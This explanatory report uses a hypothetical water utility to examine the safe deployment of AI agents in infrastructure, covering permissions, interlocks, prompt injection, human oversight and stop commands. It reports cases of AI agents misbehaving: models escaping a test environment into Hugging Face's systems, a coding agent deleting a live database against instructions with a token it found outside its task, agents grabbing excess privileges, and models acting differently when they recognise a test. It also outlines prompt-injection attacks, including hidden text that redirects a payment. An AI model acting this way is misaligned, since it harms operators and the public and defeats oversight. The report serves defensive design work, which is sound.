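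Training needed far more experience than the replica could provide. The researchers collected data for 40,000 measurement periods over 14 days and used it to build a faster simulator. Modelling the traffic properly would have taken about 100 million periods, or 95 years of data, so they assumed that traffic depends only on what the attacker is doing at the time.

Le and Stadler then tested the trained agents on the replica against three types of attacker, with 20 attacks of each type. The best agent performed almost as well as one that could see everything the attacker did. But it did worse on the replica than in the simulator, as they had expected, because the simulator was only an approximation. The replica is also an approximation of a real plant, so a further drop seems likely there. Le and Stadler plan to test the method on industrial equipment next.

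Sixty attacks are also too few to support a strong claim. Even if the agent had handled every one perfectly, the rule of three would show only that its failure rate was likely no more than 1 in 20. The researchers did not study whether the method works on other networks, and they left operational safety, which would limit when the agent may reset things, to future work. Pogorelec (2026) also points out in *Turn it off and on again, but for critical infrastructure* that the best agent tracks the attacker using a model that includes a description of the attacker's behavior, which a real defender would not have.

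Pogorelec also suggests a more cautious use of the research. A screen could show operators the probability that an intruder has taken over each computer, and the operators would decide whether to reboot it. This would keep much of the benefit and require much less proof.

### Whether test behaviour carries over

A language model that recognises a test might behave more carefully than it would in service. This is another reason for a utility not to assume that an agent will behave in a plant as it did in a simulator.

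A test can also affect real systems. OpenAI's models, for example, escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems. Those models were working on a hacking benchmark with some safeguards off, so an agent that controls pumps might never do anything similar. But a utility that tests an agent on a copy of its controls should still make sure the copy has no connection to the real pumps.

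### Enough miles to measure

Driverless cars are the rare case in which an autonomous system has enough real exposure for a statistical comparison. Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. Waymo compares their crashes with those of human drivers in the same areas:

| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human drivers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
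| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% fewer |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% fewer |

These are the company's own figures, but it bases them on crash reports that US law requires and publishes the data so that others can repeat the analysis. An independent study of roughly 50 million miles found 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026).

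Cars are easier to assess than water plants because there are many of them, they meet difficult situations every day, and human drivers crash often enough to provide a benchmark. A fleet would need to drive about 14 million miles without a serious crash to show, by the rule of three, that it does no worse than the human rate of 0.21 per million miles, and Waymo has driven 19 times that distance.

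Even so, parts of the data can be too small to support a conclusion on their own. In Atlanta, Waymo's cars had no serious-injury crashes in 8.6 million miles. That record is consistent with a true rate as high as 0.35 per million miles, above the human rate there of 0.22, so the Atlanta data alone cannot show that the cars have fewer such crashes than human drivers. The overall figures also cannot be extended to other conditions, because the comparison leaves out freeways, from which California barred the cars in November, and the cities it covers get little snow.

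Before releasing each version, Waymo judges whether its cars are safe enough using a safety case, which is a structured argument backed by test results. It later uses crash statistics to check that judgement, but does not treat them as proof that the cars are safe enough. Infrastructure operators would need the same kind of argument before deployment, and would have much less data to check it against afterwards.

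At an average of 20 miles an hour, 271 million miles would be about 13.6 million hours of driving, less than half the failure-free time needed to support a claim of one failure per 10 million hours. Even matching a utility's present performance could take years to demonstrate. If chlorine on the farthest street fell below the minimum three times in the past ten years, the agent would need to run for ten years without such a drop to show that it does no worse.

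### How limits and interlocks reduce the proof required

Supporters of staged adoption reply that an agent does not have to meet a strict target by itself. Process engineers already work this way. IEC 61511, the related standard for process plants, does not let designers assume that an ordinary controller has less than one dangerous failure per 100,000 hours unless they built it to the safety standard. They use separate protection to meet stricter targets.

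Suppose the water utility's agent orders an overdose once per 10,000 hours and the interlock fails to stop one overdose in 100. If the two fail independently, an overdose gets through once per million hours. Showing that rate directly would take 340 years, but the utility could support the agent's failure rate with 3.4 years of operation in which it orders no overdose, and the interlock's with conventional records and regular tests.

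This saving is the best answer to the thousands of years in the table, but it depends heavily on the interlock failing independently of whatever causes the overdose. If the cause of one overdose in ten also disables the interlock, perhaps because the same deposit has fouled both chlorine sensors, overdoses get through about once per 100,000 hours, ten times as often as the simple calculation predicts. The agent must also trigger the interlock only rarely. An interlock designed to act once a year may not be good enough if the agent triggers it every week.

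Limits on the task can further reduce the evidence needed. If the agent may only raise the chlorine setpoint above the operator's choice of 1.2 mg/L, and never beyond 1.6, its worst failure on low chlorine is to leave the setpoint at 1.2, where it would be today. The utility can establish this by testing that the limit holds, without years of evidence. The agent could still leave the town worse off if operators come to rely on it and stop watching for storms themselves.

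Permission to lower the setpoint is different, because the interlock does not cover low chlorine and a low reading would come too late for anyone to correct the mistake. A fixed minimum setpoint of 1.1 mg/L makes a mistake less severe, but in a storm that leaves only 15% of the chlorine, the water reaching the street would still contain only 0.17 mg/L, which is below the legal minimum. The utility has little to rely on for this permission except the agent's own record, which would take five years to cover even 30 storms.

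## Restricting what an agent is permitted to do

Limits on an agent reduce the proof an operator needs, but only if the agent cannot get around them. Permissions meet this condition because separate software or hardware refuses any action outside them, whatever the model outputs. The model may fail to follow an instruction such as "never lower the chlorine dose at night", so an instruction does not count as a limit here.

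The usual rule is least privilege, which gives an agent only the permissions its current task requires. Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder set it out in 1975. Most organisations assigned permissions by job role instead, because nobody could reissue an employee's access for every task. *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (2026) argues that this is possible for agents, because their tasks arrive as text and software can work out the necessary permissions from it. Current practice still grants far more access than tasks require. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) cites one vendor's analysis in which the users and programs on several cloud services used only 1% of the permissions they held.

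### From plant data to commands

The hypothetical water utility can restrict its agent at several points between the data it reads and the equipment it controls, starting with the network connection. A one-way link lets data leave the plant's control network but lets nothing in. The strictest kind, a data diode, is hardware with a transmitter on the plant side and only a receiver on the other, so even someone with a stolen password cannot send a command through it. CISA recommends one-way transfer for data that has to reach business networks. It also prefers that the plant push data out to the AI rather than give the AI a standing connection into the plant. An agent behind a one-way link can forecast demand or recommend a dose but cannot start a pump, though it can still do harm if an operator follows its bad advice.

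An agent that controls equipment needs a way to send messages to it. The utility can route those messages through a gateway, a small program that accepts a few kinds of message and rejects all others.

The gateway should identify which agent is sending each message. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend that every agent have its own cryptographic keys, that operators keep a registry of approved agents, and that credentials expire when a job is complete. If the pumping agent and the reporting agent shared one permanent password, a thief who got it from the reporting agent could still start pumps months later, and the log would not show which agent's access the thief had used. Many older controllers cannot check passwords, so the gateway must check them instead.

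The gateway also holds a list of the tools each agent may use and denies everything else. A list of forbidden tools would be weaker, because it fails as soon as someone installs a new tool and forgets to add it.

Restricting an agent by tool name alone is not enough, because one tool can do both harmless and harmful things. *Ajar* (Sharma, Lin and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that reads a landlord's notice and raises the user's standing rent payment from 1,100 to 1,200. An attacker has hidden text in the notice asking the agent to redirect a different standing payment to the attacker's account. Both changes use the same tool, so a rule based on its name must allow both or block both. A rule that also specifies the payment, the recipient and the amount can allow the rent increase and block the redirection. At the water utility, the equivalent rule accepts a chlorine setpoint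 only within a permitted range.

Finally, the gateway has to check every action when the agent requests it, since a permission that was right at start-up may be wrong an hour later. In one of the Australian Signals Directorate's scenarios, a customer support agent keeps relying on old approvals after an attacker has compromised its scheduling software, and the attacker then moves to the agents that handle billing and refunds. *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (Jing, 2026) proposes a stricter check in which each approval works once, and only for the exact command that the checking software examined, so nobody can substitute another command after the check.

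### Limits on the dose and how fast it changes

Limits on the dose itself belong in the local controller, next to the equipment, where they still apply if an attacker takes over both the agent and the gateway. Suppose the agent's vendor suggests a band of 0.5 to 2.0 mg/L for the chlorine setpoint and a maximum change of 0.1 mg/L every 15 minutes. If the setpoint is 1.0 mg/L and a faulty agent raises it as fast as it can, the time to reach the upper limit is:

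(2.0 − 1.0) ÷ 0.1 × 15 minutes = 150 minutes

The operator has two and a half hours to notice and take back control. Even at the upper limit, the water contains only half the legal maximum of 4.0 mg/L.

The same limits protect the town much less when the dose is falling. On an ordinary day, a quarter of the chlorine remains when the water reaches the farthest street, where the level must be at least 0.2 mg/L.

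| Change in setpoint (mg/L) | Shortest time | Chlorine at the farthest street (mg/L) |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 to 2.0 | 150 minutes | 0.50 |
| 1.0 to 0.8 | 30 minutes | 0.20 |
| 1.0 to 0.5 | 75 minutes | 0.125 |

The vendor's lower limit matches Missouri's minimum for water entering the pipes. The utility follows that minimum, but it is too low for the farthest street. A faulty agent could use up the whole safety margin in half an hour, and no reading on that street would show it for 30 hours. The rate limit therefore helps only if an alarm alerts the operator to the setpoint itself.

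A better design limits decreases more tightly than increases. The controller could reject any setpoint below 1.1 mg/L and allow decreases of only 0.1 mg/L every six hours, while keeping the vendor's rate for increases. In a storm, the agent could still raise the setpoint from 1.2 to 1.4 mg/L in 30 minutes. Slow decreases waste a little chlorine but give staff most of a shift to question each one.

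### A simple controller in reserve

An agent can stay inside its band, obey the rate limit and still choose the wrong dose. Runtime assurance deals with this by keeping a second, simpler controller ready. The agent runs the plant while a monitor watches the plant's condition. If the plant gets close to the edge of a region known to be safe, the monitor hands control to the simple controller, which engineers have verified in advance. Engineers have used versions of this idea, including the Simplex architecture, since the 1990s. The approach is attractive for AI because engineers need to verify only the monitor and the simple controller, not the agent.

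The monitor has to switch while the simple controller can still recover. Suppose the tanks must stay above three metres, the level can fall by 0.5 metres an hour with the pumps off, and a pump takes 30 minutes to stop the fall. The level could then drop another 0.25 metres after the switch. If the monitor checks every 15 minutes, the level could also drop 0.125 metres before the monitor responds. It must therefore switch at:

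3 + 0.25 + 0.125 = 3.375 metres

Chlorine is harder to protect in this way because the reading that matters arrives 30 hours late. The monitor would have to predict that reading from the setpoint, the travel time and how fast the river water is using up chlorine. It should also use a different sensor from the agent's, so that one bad reading cannot affect both.

The simple controller has to be safe in the conditions that trigger the switch to it. In a bad storm, the usual setpoint of 1.2 mg/L would leave the farthest street below the minimum chlorine level. A fallback setpoint of 1.4 mg/L would keep that street above the minimum, provided the simple controller also stopped holding water in the tanks to save electricity.

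The interlock is the last barrier, and it limits the agent only if the agent cannot access it. The utility's interlock is separate from its control system, but in a plant that combines control and protection in one device, the trip point may be a software setting that an agent with engineering access could change. A useful test is whether someone with every password in the plant could change the trip point without touching the equipment.

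That interlock doesn't prevent low chlorine, but the utility could install equipment that maintains a minimum dose. One pump on a separate circuit could run at a fixed speed, supplying 1.0 mg/L at normal flow, and the agent could control only a second pump that adds more. If the agent stopped its pump, the farthest street would still get 0.25 mg/L on an ordinary day, though not in a storm.

### Prompt injection and the confused deputy

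A language model receives its instructions and its data as text and cannot reliably tell them apart. Prompt injection exploits this by placing instructions in material the model reads. The Australian Signals Directorate gives the example of a phishing email that causes an email-monitoring agent to download malware. The attacker needs access only to something the agent will read, such as a web page or, at the water utility, a contractor's note attached to a maintenance order.

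In a related problem, called the confused deputy, someone with few privileges gets a more privileged program to act for them. In one scenario in the guidance, an agent installs software patches and can write to any file on the company's devices. An insider who is not in the privileged IT group asks it to apply a patch and "clean up the firewall logs". The agent deletes the logs because its own permissions allow it to. Such actions can be hard to detect because the records show a trusted agent doing them.

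An operator can prevent much of this by checking the requester's permissions as well as the agent's. The insider could not delete the logs directly, so the agent should not be able to delete them on the insider's behalf.

That check does not stop an injection when the person asking is fully authorised. If the night operator asks the agent to summarise the contractor's notes, an instruction hidden in them could cause the agent to use the operator's authority to change the dose. Least privilege by task helps here, because writing a summary requires no permission to change anything. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (2025) describes least privilege as necessary against prompt injection but recommends that operators combine it with defences that separate instructions from data.

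### Permitted actions that combine into harm

An agent can do damage through a sequence of actions that are each permitted. DeBardeleben (2026), in *Accountability Asymmetry and Structural Trust in Autonomous AI Systems*, imagines an agent at a scientific computing centre trying to recover a failed physics simulation. The agent is permitted to change the settings and rerun the job. It could get the job to finish by increasing the numerical damping, accepting less precise results or switching off a diagnostic check. Any of these might hide the physical problem that made the simulation fail.

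Something similar could happen at the water utility. Suppose the agent is permitted to mark a sensor as faulty, reschedule routine water samples and lower the chlorine setpoint to 1.1 mg/L. During a storm, the sensor on the farthest street correctly reports low chlorine. The agent mistakes the reading for a fault and ignores that sensor, postpones the next sample because a technician is busy, and lowers the dose because the other readings look normal. The gateway would allow every step, and the interlock would not respond.

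Testing every combination of permitted actions becomes impractical as their number grows. An agent with 20 permitted actions has 190 pairs and 1,140 sets of three, not counting the order of the actions or the values it could send. An agent with five has only ten of each, which is a good reason to remove permissions that are convenient but not necessary.

The utility can also divide the work so that the agent that sets the dose cannot decide which sensors to trust. DeBardeleben argues that the process proposing an action should not be its only approver and auditor. This separation helps less if both agents run on the same model. A limit on the result, such as the predicted chlorine level at the farthest street, also helps because it applies no matter which actions produce that result.

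### Two cases of excess permission

In April 2026, Cursor, a coding agent running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the live customer database of PocketOS, which makes software for car rental businesses. During a routine task, the agent tried to fix a credentials problem by deleting a storage volume, which nobody had asked it to do. *An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database* (Mallett, 2026) reports that the deletion took nine seconds and led to a 30-hour outage. The agent had reportedly been instructed not to take destructive or irreversible actions without permission, and afterwards it listed the safety rules it had broken.

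The agent used a token (a string of characters that works like a password) that it had found in a file unrelated to its task. PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, quoted in The Daily WTF's *Empty Pockets*, said the company had created the token to manage web domains and did not know it also had "blanket authority" over other operations. The hosting company, Railway, largely accepts the criticism. Writing for Railway in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab says that narrower tokens existed but the process for creating one did not make the right choice obvious.

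Railway recovered the data. Its dashboard already gave customers 48 hours to undo a deletion, but the agent had used an older API endpoint that deleted data immediately. Railway has since added the 48-hour delay to that endpoint too. A water plant can't undo an action this way, so the delay has to come before the action takes full effect, as it does with a rate limit.

*Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* argues for least privilege on the grounds that an agent, however capable, cannot misuse a credential it never receives. The case shows that this holds only if nobody has left another credential within the agent's reach. Before connecting an agent, the utility should look for controller passwords in old scripts and on engineers' laptops. Software barriers can also fail. In the July break-in at Hugging Face, OpenAI's models got out of their test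 environment through a previously unknown vulnerability. DeBardeleben reports that Hugging Face later reconstructed about 17,600 of their actions.

The second case involves Kiro, Amazon's AI coding agent, and Amazon disputes the reported cause. The Financial Times, citing four people familiar with the matter, reported that an Amazon Web Services (AWS) system was interrupted for 13 hours in mid-December 2025 after engineers let Kiro make changes and it chose to "delete and recreate the environment". GeekWire's *Amazon pushes back on Financial Times report blaming AI coding tools* covers both the report and Amazon's reply.

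Amazon blamed user error, "specifically misconfigured access controls". It said the interruption affected one tool for tracking customers' cloud spending, in one of 39 regions, and that no customers had enquired about it. An AWS spokesperson told The Stack, a trade publication, that Kiro asks for authorisation by default and that the engineer was using a role with broader permissions than expected (*AWS adds safeguards, denies AI agent caused outage*). Amazon also called the involvement of AI tools "a coincidence", according to The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to delete and recreate a customer-facing system*.

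Amazon employees also told the Financial Times that AI tools had been involved in another recent disruption. Amazon called the claim that the disruption affected AWS "entirely false", but a spokesperson later told GeekWire that it had happened elsewhere in the company.

Amazon is right that a person or an ordinary script with the same role could have done the same damage. The AI may still have made a difference, because an engineer might have chosen a less drastic fix. Whether the problem was the role's permissions or the AI's choice of fix, it is a reason to narrow permissions. Amazon has since required peer review for access to live systems.

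### Access control at a cloud provider

Malik, Jayasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Decentralized Granular Access Control for Agentic AI Systems in Critical Infrastructure*, describe a permission system in daily use. The authors work at Microsoft, and the system covers more than 20 agents that help run a major cloud provider's network across hundreds of data centres. It protects computer networks rather than physical plant. Every request has to pass five layers of checks, shown here with possible equivalents at the water utility:

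| Layer | Example from the paper | At the water utility |
|---|---|---|
| Platform | Requires membership of an approved group | The agent is in the registry |
| Tool | Allows the network map but not the route to devices | Allows the setpoint tool but not the engineering software |
| Function | Allows looking up a device but not changing its configuration | Allows reading a pump's status but not reprogramming it |
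| Parameter | Refuses values that name live systems | Refuses setpoints outside the band |
| Context | Only during an active incident, and for at most ten devices | Only while an operator is on duty |

Each request also carries the identity of the person who delegated the task, and the agent can do only what both its own permissions and that person's permissions allow. This defends against the confused deputy problem, in which someone uses the agent to do something they aren't permitted to do themselves.

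Agents cannot directly change the core platform or network devices. They have to pass the work to a playbook, a fixed sequence of steps that engineers have written, reviewed and tested. They also cannot start the multi-person approval process for a high-risk change.

Malik and colleagues report no unauthorised changes in eight months, and say the system blocked all 47 attempts it detected to gain extra privileges. The lack of unauthorised changes is partly due to the design, which gave the agents no permission to make the most dangerous changes. It is good evidence that these limits worked, but not that the agents would have been safe without them. It also excludes harmful changes that were authorised, such as any made because an agent chose the wrong playbook.

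The checks took an average of 3.2 milliseconds and wrongly refused 0.3% of legitimate operations, or one or two of the agents' 450 daily operations. Agents regularly tried to use tools outside their permissions because the models had hallucinated abilities they did not have, so the paper calls denial by default essential. Most refusals happened at the parameter layer. Without limits there, an agent permitted to look up devices could have mapped the entire network.

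Several of the limitations the paper lists would matter to a small utility. The person who delegates a task must have an active session, so the agent may be unavailable when something goes wrong at night. The parameter rules match text patterns, which cannot express every constraint. For instance, limiting how far today's dose may fall below yesterday's would need other software. The system does not fully handle agents that pass information to one another. It also relies on the teams writing the rules to understand security, and a plant with five operators may have nobody who does.

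### What permission systems achieve and what they cost

Agents often take more access than they need when it is available. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* cites a test of 11 agents in 544 scenarios, where six of the agents chose an over-privileged tool more than 30% of the time although a more limited one would have worked. *SkillScope* (2026) examined "skills", packages of instructions and code that people add to agents, and found that 7,033 of 16,743 test tasks (42%) triggered actions beyond what the user had asked for. *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (2026) proposes instructions and extra training that teach agents to prefer limited tools. These could reduce the number of bad requests, but the operator still needs a way to refuse the rest.

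*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) describes a system in which a language model writes rules for each task, setting which tools an agent may use and with what values, and revises them as the agent learns more. A separate program checks each revision by formal logic. A revision takes effect at once if it only removes permissions, but needs approval if it adds any. An attacker who fools the model therefore cannot expand what the agent may do without that approval.

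Progent cut the success rate of attacks from 39.9% to 1.0% on AgentDojo, a benchmark of office, travel and banking tasks with malicious instructions hidden in the data, and from 70.3% to 3.9% on a second benchmark. In these tests, every expansion of the agent's permissions was approved automatically. When a person reviewed the rules, the rate on AgentDojo fell to zero. Only 6% of revisions needed approval.

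An agent can have many permissions it doesn't need even when few attacks on it succeed, because the benchmark counts only what the agent tried. Sharma and colleagues instead tested whether five permission systems would allow thousands of actions that 97 AgentDojo tasks did not need. They weighted each action by the harm it could do, from 1 for a harmless read to 27 for an irreversible payment. A system that blocks nine unnecessary reads of weight 1 but allows one unnecessary payment of weight 27 still allows 27 ÷ 36, or 75%, of the unnecessary actions by weight.

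| System | Weighted excess left open | Drop in tasks completed (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Permission Assistant | 8.1% | 11.3 |
| CaMeL | 9.0% | 21.6 |
| Progent | 10.3% | 0.0 |
| AC4A | 11.1% | 35.1 |
| Claude Code's Auto mode | 30.1% | 3.4 |

These figures are for the stronger of two models that made or informed the decisions. With the weaker one, AC4A's reduction in completed tasks rose to 46.4 points. Progent's excess falls to 3.4% when counted over every step of a task, because its rules tighten as the agent works. The table shows no simple trade-off between safety and usefulness, since AC4A left slightly more open than Progent but reduced task completion far more.

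For comparison, a plain list of permitted tool names left 35.5% of the weighted excess open. Rules that also fixed the exact values left 0.2%, but the researchers wrote them from the benchmark's own solutions, which nobody has in ordinary use.

Jing found a different drawback in a design that separates planning, checking, carrying out and auditing an action. The design reduced successful attacks from 98.3% to 7.7% in a benchmark of 313 cases, but it wrongly refused 11.1% of legitimate actions. Such refusals are mostly a nuisance in an office, but at the water utility one could block an increase in the chlorine dose during a storm. The utility would need to count wrongful refusals as safety failures too.

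Somebody also has to write the rules. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* calls this an unsolved problem for general-purpose agents, whose users may know nothing about security and can ask for almost anything. Rules for a dosing agent are easier to write because it does the same job every day, so an engineer can work out the permitted values once and test them on the controller. A dosing agent can therefore get much closer to the 0.2% result than an office assistant can, as long as its job stays narrow. It loses that advantage if it also reads maintenance logs and emails suppliers. The advantage also shrinks if the agent works by clicking on an operator's screen, because rules like Progent's apply to named tools and values and cannot yet cover a click.

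## Whether people can oversee an agent that runs infrastructure

Permission rules still leave some decisions to people. At the hypothetical water utility, the agent may raise the chlorine dose by itself but needs the night operator's approval to lower it, and the operator can take back control at any time. This protects the town only if the operator can recognise a bad decision and correct it before the water leaves the plant.

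### What an overseer needs

To oversee an agent, an operator needs information, time, competence, authority and a working way to intervene. If any one of these is missing, the other four can be useless.

| Requirement | At the water utility | How it can be missing |
|---|---|---|
| Information | The operator sees the river's condition and the predicted chlorine at the farthest street | The screen shows only "Lower setpoint to 1.1 mg/L?" |
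| Time | The operator has a few quiet minutes to check | The request arrives while a water main is bursting |
| Competence | The operator could work out the dose without the agent | The utility hired the operator after the agent took over dosing |
| Authority | The operator may refuse a change or switch the agent off | The manager demands a written explanation for every refusal |
| A way to intervene | A stop control cuts the agent off | The control stops the agent but not the commands it has queued |

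Sharma and Pursiainen warn that a constant stream of AI alerts can overload operators, who may then respond late or misread something critical. The Australian Signals Directorate says that agents can work faster than people can monitor them.

An operator who steps in only when something looks wrong also needs a signal that separates bad actions from merely unusual ones, as *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) points out. On a stormy night, for example, raising the chlorine setpoint to 1.4 mg/L is unusual but correct. An alarm that flags unusual commands would go off for that change, but not if the agent left the setpoint at 1.2, which would leave the farthest street short of chlorine.

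### The ironies of automation

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained why oversight is hard in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a paper about industrial plants. Designers automate the work they know how to automate and leave the rest to the operator. The operator is left mostly to watch the automation and take over when it fails, and people are bad at both.

Bainbridge cited research showing that even motivated people cannot closely watch a display for more than about half an hour when little happens on it. Taking over from an automated system is difficult because skills fade without use and because an operator needs a feel for what the process has been doing. In plants run by hand, operators might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get that feel. Someone who takes over from an agent in an emergency has no such preparation.

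If a utility uses a computer because it makes better or faster decisions than an operator can, the operator cannot check those decisions as they happen and can only judge whether the results look acceptable. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automation, which rarely needs an operator to intervene, may require the most spending on operator training.

In 1995, Mica Endsley and Esin Kiris tested how people perform when automation fails. Participants made navigation decisions with an expert system, at levels of automation ranging from none to full. After the system failed, people who had worked with full automation took longer to decide than people who had worked without any. They had perceived the information in front of them but understood it less well. People who had kept part of the decision lost less understanding. This suggests that an operator who chooses between several options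 will be readier to take over than one who watches the agent choose.

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on an automated system's output instead of looking for and weighing other information. It causes errors of commission, such as approving too low a dose because the agent proposed it, and errors of omission, such as overlooking a tank's falling level because the agent raised no alarm. In a 2010 review of the research, Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey found this bias in experts as well as beginners, and concluded that training and instructions do not prevent it. They also found that people monitor automation less well when other tasks compete for their attention, as they do for a lone operator on a night shift.

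Language models may make the problem worse. *AI-induced deskilling in orthopedic surgery* argues that a fluent, coherent recommendation leads people to put less effort into thinking of alternatives. The utility could show the operator the river and chlorine readings before the agent's recommendation, so that the operator forms a view first.

### What experiments with operators have tested

Automation bias is well established, but how strongly it affects professionals doing their own jobs is less certain. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with AI help. They corrected the AI's mistakes less often when a correction took extra effort or when they had a more favourable view of AI. Labelling data is very different from running a plant, though, and most research doesn't study professionals at work. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*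 (2026) found that 20 of 22 studies of how people rely on AI used lay people or crowd workers.

Whether a study finds automation bias seems to depend a lot on who takes part. In *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025), nine studies found automation bias and four did not. In all four that did not, experts did tasks that fitted their work. When studies of experts doing realistic tasks did find bias, the evidence was much weaker. Many of the other participants were paid online workers with little reason to check the AI carefully. Water operators have much better reasons to check, partly because they drink the same water.

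Experiments closer to a control room mostly use simulators. *Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation* gave 204 students a simulated air traffic control job, with more automation for half of them. When the automation missed a conflict between aircraft, the students with less automation resolved it faster. This agrees with Endsley and Kiris. Trained controllers might have coped better with the extra automation, though.

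*Mapping the Human Performance Envelope Through Multivariate Information Transfer* used a 24-minute air traffic simulation with more than 15 aircraft on average. Participants spent eight minutes with extra automated tools, eight with roughly today's tools, and eight with automation that malfunctioned. This design tests a sudden loss of help, but it cannot reproduce the complacency that may develop after an agent has almost always been right for three years.

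*Managing the unexpected* (2025) simulated the control room of a formaldehyde plant. Its 92 participants had training in chemical engineering, but their average age was 25 and only some knew control-room work. The researchers split them into four groups of 23 and gave each a different level of support, with one group receiving AI advice. They studied whether operators' behaviour could predict correct responses to alarms. A utility's software could use such predictions to warn a colleague when the operator on duty seems to be struggling. But the groups were so small that a moderate benefit or harm from the AI could go undetected.

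An overseer must also judge how good the AI is. In one experiment in *How humans evaluate AI systems for person detection in automatic train operation* (2025), 33 people evaluated software that detects people near railway tracks. The experiment compared perfect detection with software that missed people and software that both missed people and raised false alarms. The participants came from a university's volunteer pool, so the experiment is better evidence of how the public judges such software than of how railway staff do.

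Evidence from working control rooms is even thinner. *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures* (2025) describes GridOptions, one of the first AI advisory tools in a transmission grid's control room. It offers operators several plans for relieving congestion and leaves them in full control. Offering a choice fits what Endsley and Kiris found, but the paper describes the use of such tools in control rooms as still at an early stage. *Explainable artificial intelligence in air traffic control* describes controllers also shifting from directing aircraft to overseeing automated systems. In *Human-AI interaction in safety-critical network infrastructures*, one person typically makes the final decision.

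Nobody has yet published the experiment that would help the water utility most, in which experienced operators supervise a mostly reliable agent for months while researchers count how many of the agent's mistakes the operators catch.

### How people supervise coding agents

The largest measurements of people supervising agents come from software. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, originally asked users to approve each command that could change something. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that new users let it run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, while users with around 750 sessions of experience did so in more than 40%.

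Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. (A turn is one stretch of work by the agent before it stops.) Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving every step to watching and stepping in when needed. That is plausible, since the most common reason for interrupting was to supply missing technical context or a correction. But a higher interruption rate does not show that users catch the important mistakes.

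Among customers who built their own agents on Anthropic's models, people were involved in 87% of the simplest actions but only 67% of the most complex ones. People were therefore least involved in the actions they would have found hardest to check. Only 0.8% of actions appeared irreversible, so mistakes in these settings were mostly easier to undo than they would be at a water plant.

In August, Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reported that users approve 97% of permission requests. Most requests are probably safe, so the approval rate alone is weak evidence of poor oversight. The article also reports a more worrying controlled experiment, in which Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers and, partway through each session, replaced the text of one request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. Testers caught about 17% of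 the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session and about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more requests.

The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. They were working in a test environment with nothing of their own to lose, and Anthropic was promoting an automated alternative to their approval. Plant operators would probably do better than 13.6%. The decline over a session is harder to dismiss because it fits what Bainbridge and others would predict.

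Users rejected 39% of the agent's plans, compared with 3% of its individual requests. Some of those rejections surely reflect taste, but people seem to read plans more carefully. The water utility's operator might therefore do more good by approving one pumping and dosing plan at the start of the night than by approving each command that follows from it. The gateway could then refuse any command outside the plan.

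### How much an operator can review

Suppose the utility expands the agent's job to valves, alarms and maintenance orders, and the agent now takes 2,000 actions a day. If an operator spends 30 seconds on each, the daily review takes:

2,000 × 30 seconds = 60,000 seconds ≈ 16.7 hours

With one operator on duty around the clock, that is about 42 minutes of every hour. Approving only the riskiest 5% takes much less:

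100 × 30 seconds = 3,000 seconds = 50 minutes

But thirty seconds may not be enough to check a dose properly. If it takes three minutes, reviewing only the 100 riskiest actions each day would take five hours.

The time spent on review also doesn't measure how many mistakes the operator catches. Suppose 100 of the agent's 730,000 actions a year would do serious harm, and that sorting by risk sends 80 of them to the operator. The table compares a reviewer who misses 30% of harmful actions with one who misses 95%, the rate for Anthropic's testers late in their sessions.

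| What the operator reviews | Share of harmful actions missed | Stopped per year | Let through per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 2,000 a day | 30% | 70 | 30 |
| All 2,000 a day | 95% | 5 | 95 |
| The riskiest 100 a day | 30% | 56 | 44 |

Reviewing every request looks best only if the operator stays as alert on the 2,000th as on the first. Selective review lets 44 harmful actions through. The operator never sees 20 of them, a number that better sorting would reduce. The operator sees and approves the other 24, and clearer screens and fewer distractions might reduce those mistakes.

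Harmful actions are also so rare that most reviewers would read less carefully after a few weeks. Even among the 100 riskiest actions each day, only about one in 456 is harmful, so an operator who approved everything without reading it would be right 99.8% of the time.

The manager can test how carefully operators read requests by planting harmful ones that the gateway will discard even if an operator approves them. Airports test their screeners in a similar way, by inserting images of weapons into X-ray scans. Planting requests also means that operators see harmful ones more often. The 30% miss rate in the table is only an assumption, and without such a test the utility would have to guess its own.

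### A stop command has to reach the queue

An operator who spots a problem needs to stop the agent, which is more complicated than ending a program. Gleb Tsipursky states the main requirement in the title of his Water Online guest column, *A Water Utility's AI Stop Command Must Reach Every Pending Task*.

Suppose that at 2:00 a.m. the agent decides to stop a pump at 2:30 and restart it at 4:00, when electricity is cheaper. It queues the stop command in the plant's scheduling software and plans to send the restart command later. At 2:15 the operator notices that a flow sensor is faulty and shuts the agent down, but the stop command stays in the queue. The pump stops at 2:30 with four metres of water in the tanks. The level falls by half a metre an hour, and at 4:30 it passes the three-metre minimum. If the operator had left the agent running, it would have restarted the pump at 4:00, before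 the level fell that far.

To stop an agent properly, the gateway must refuse new commands from it and from any agent it has given work to. The scheduling software must cancel or hold everything the agent has queued. A person or a simple controller must then deal with any sequences the agent left half finished, and the operator needs a reading from the pump itself to confirm that it is running.

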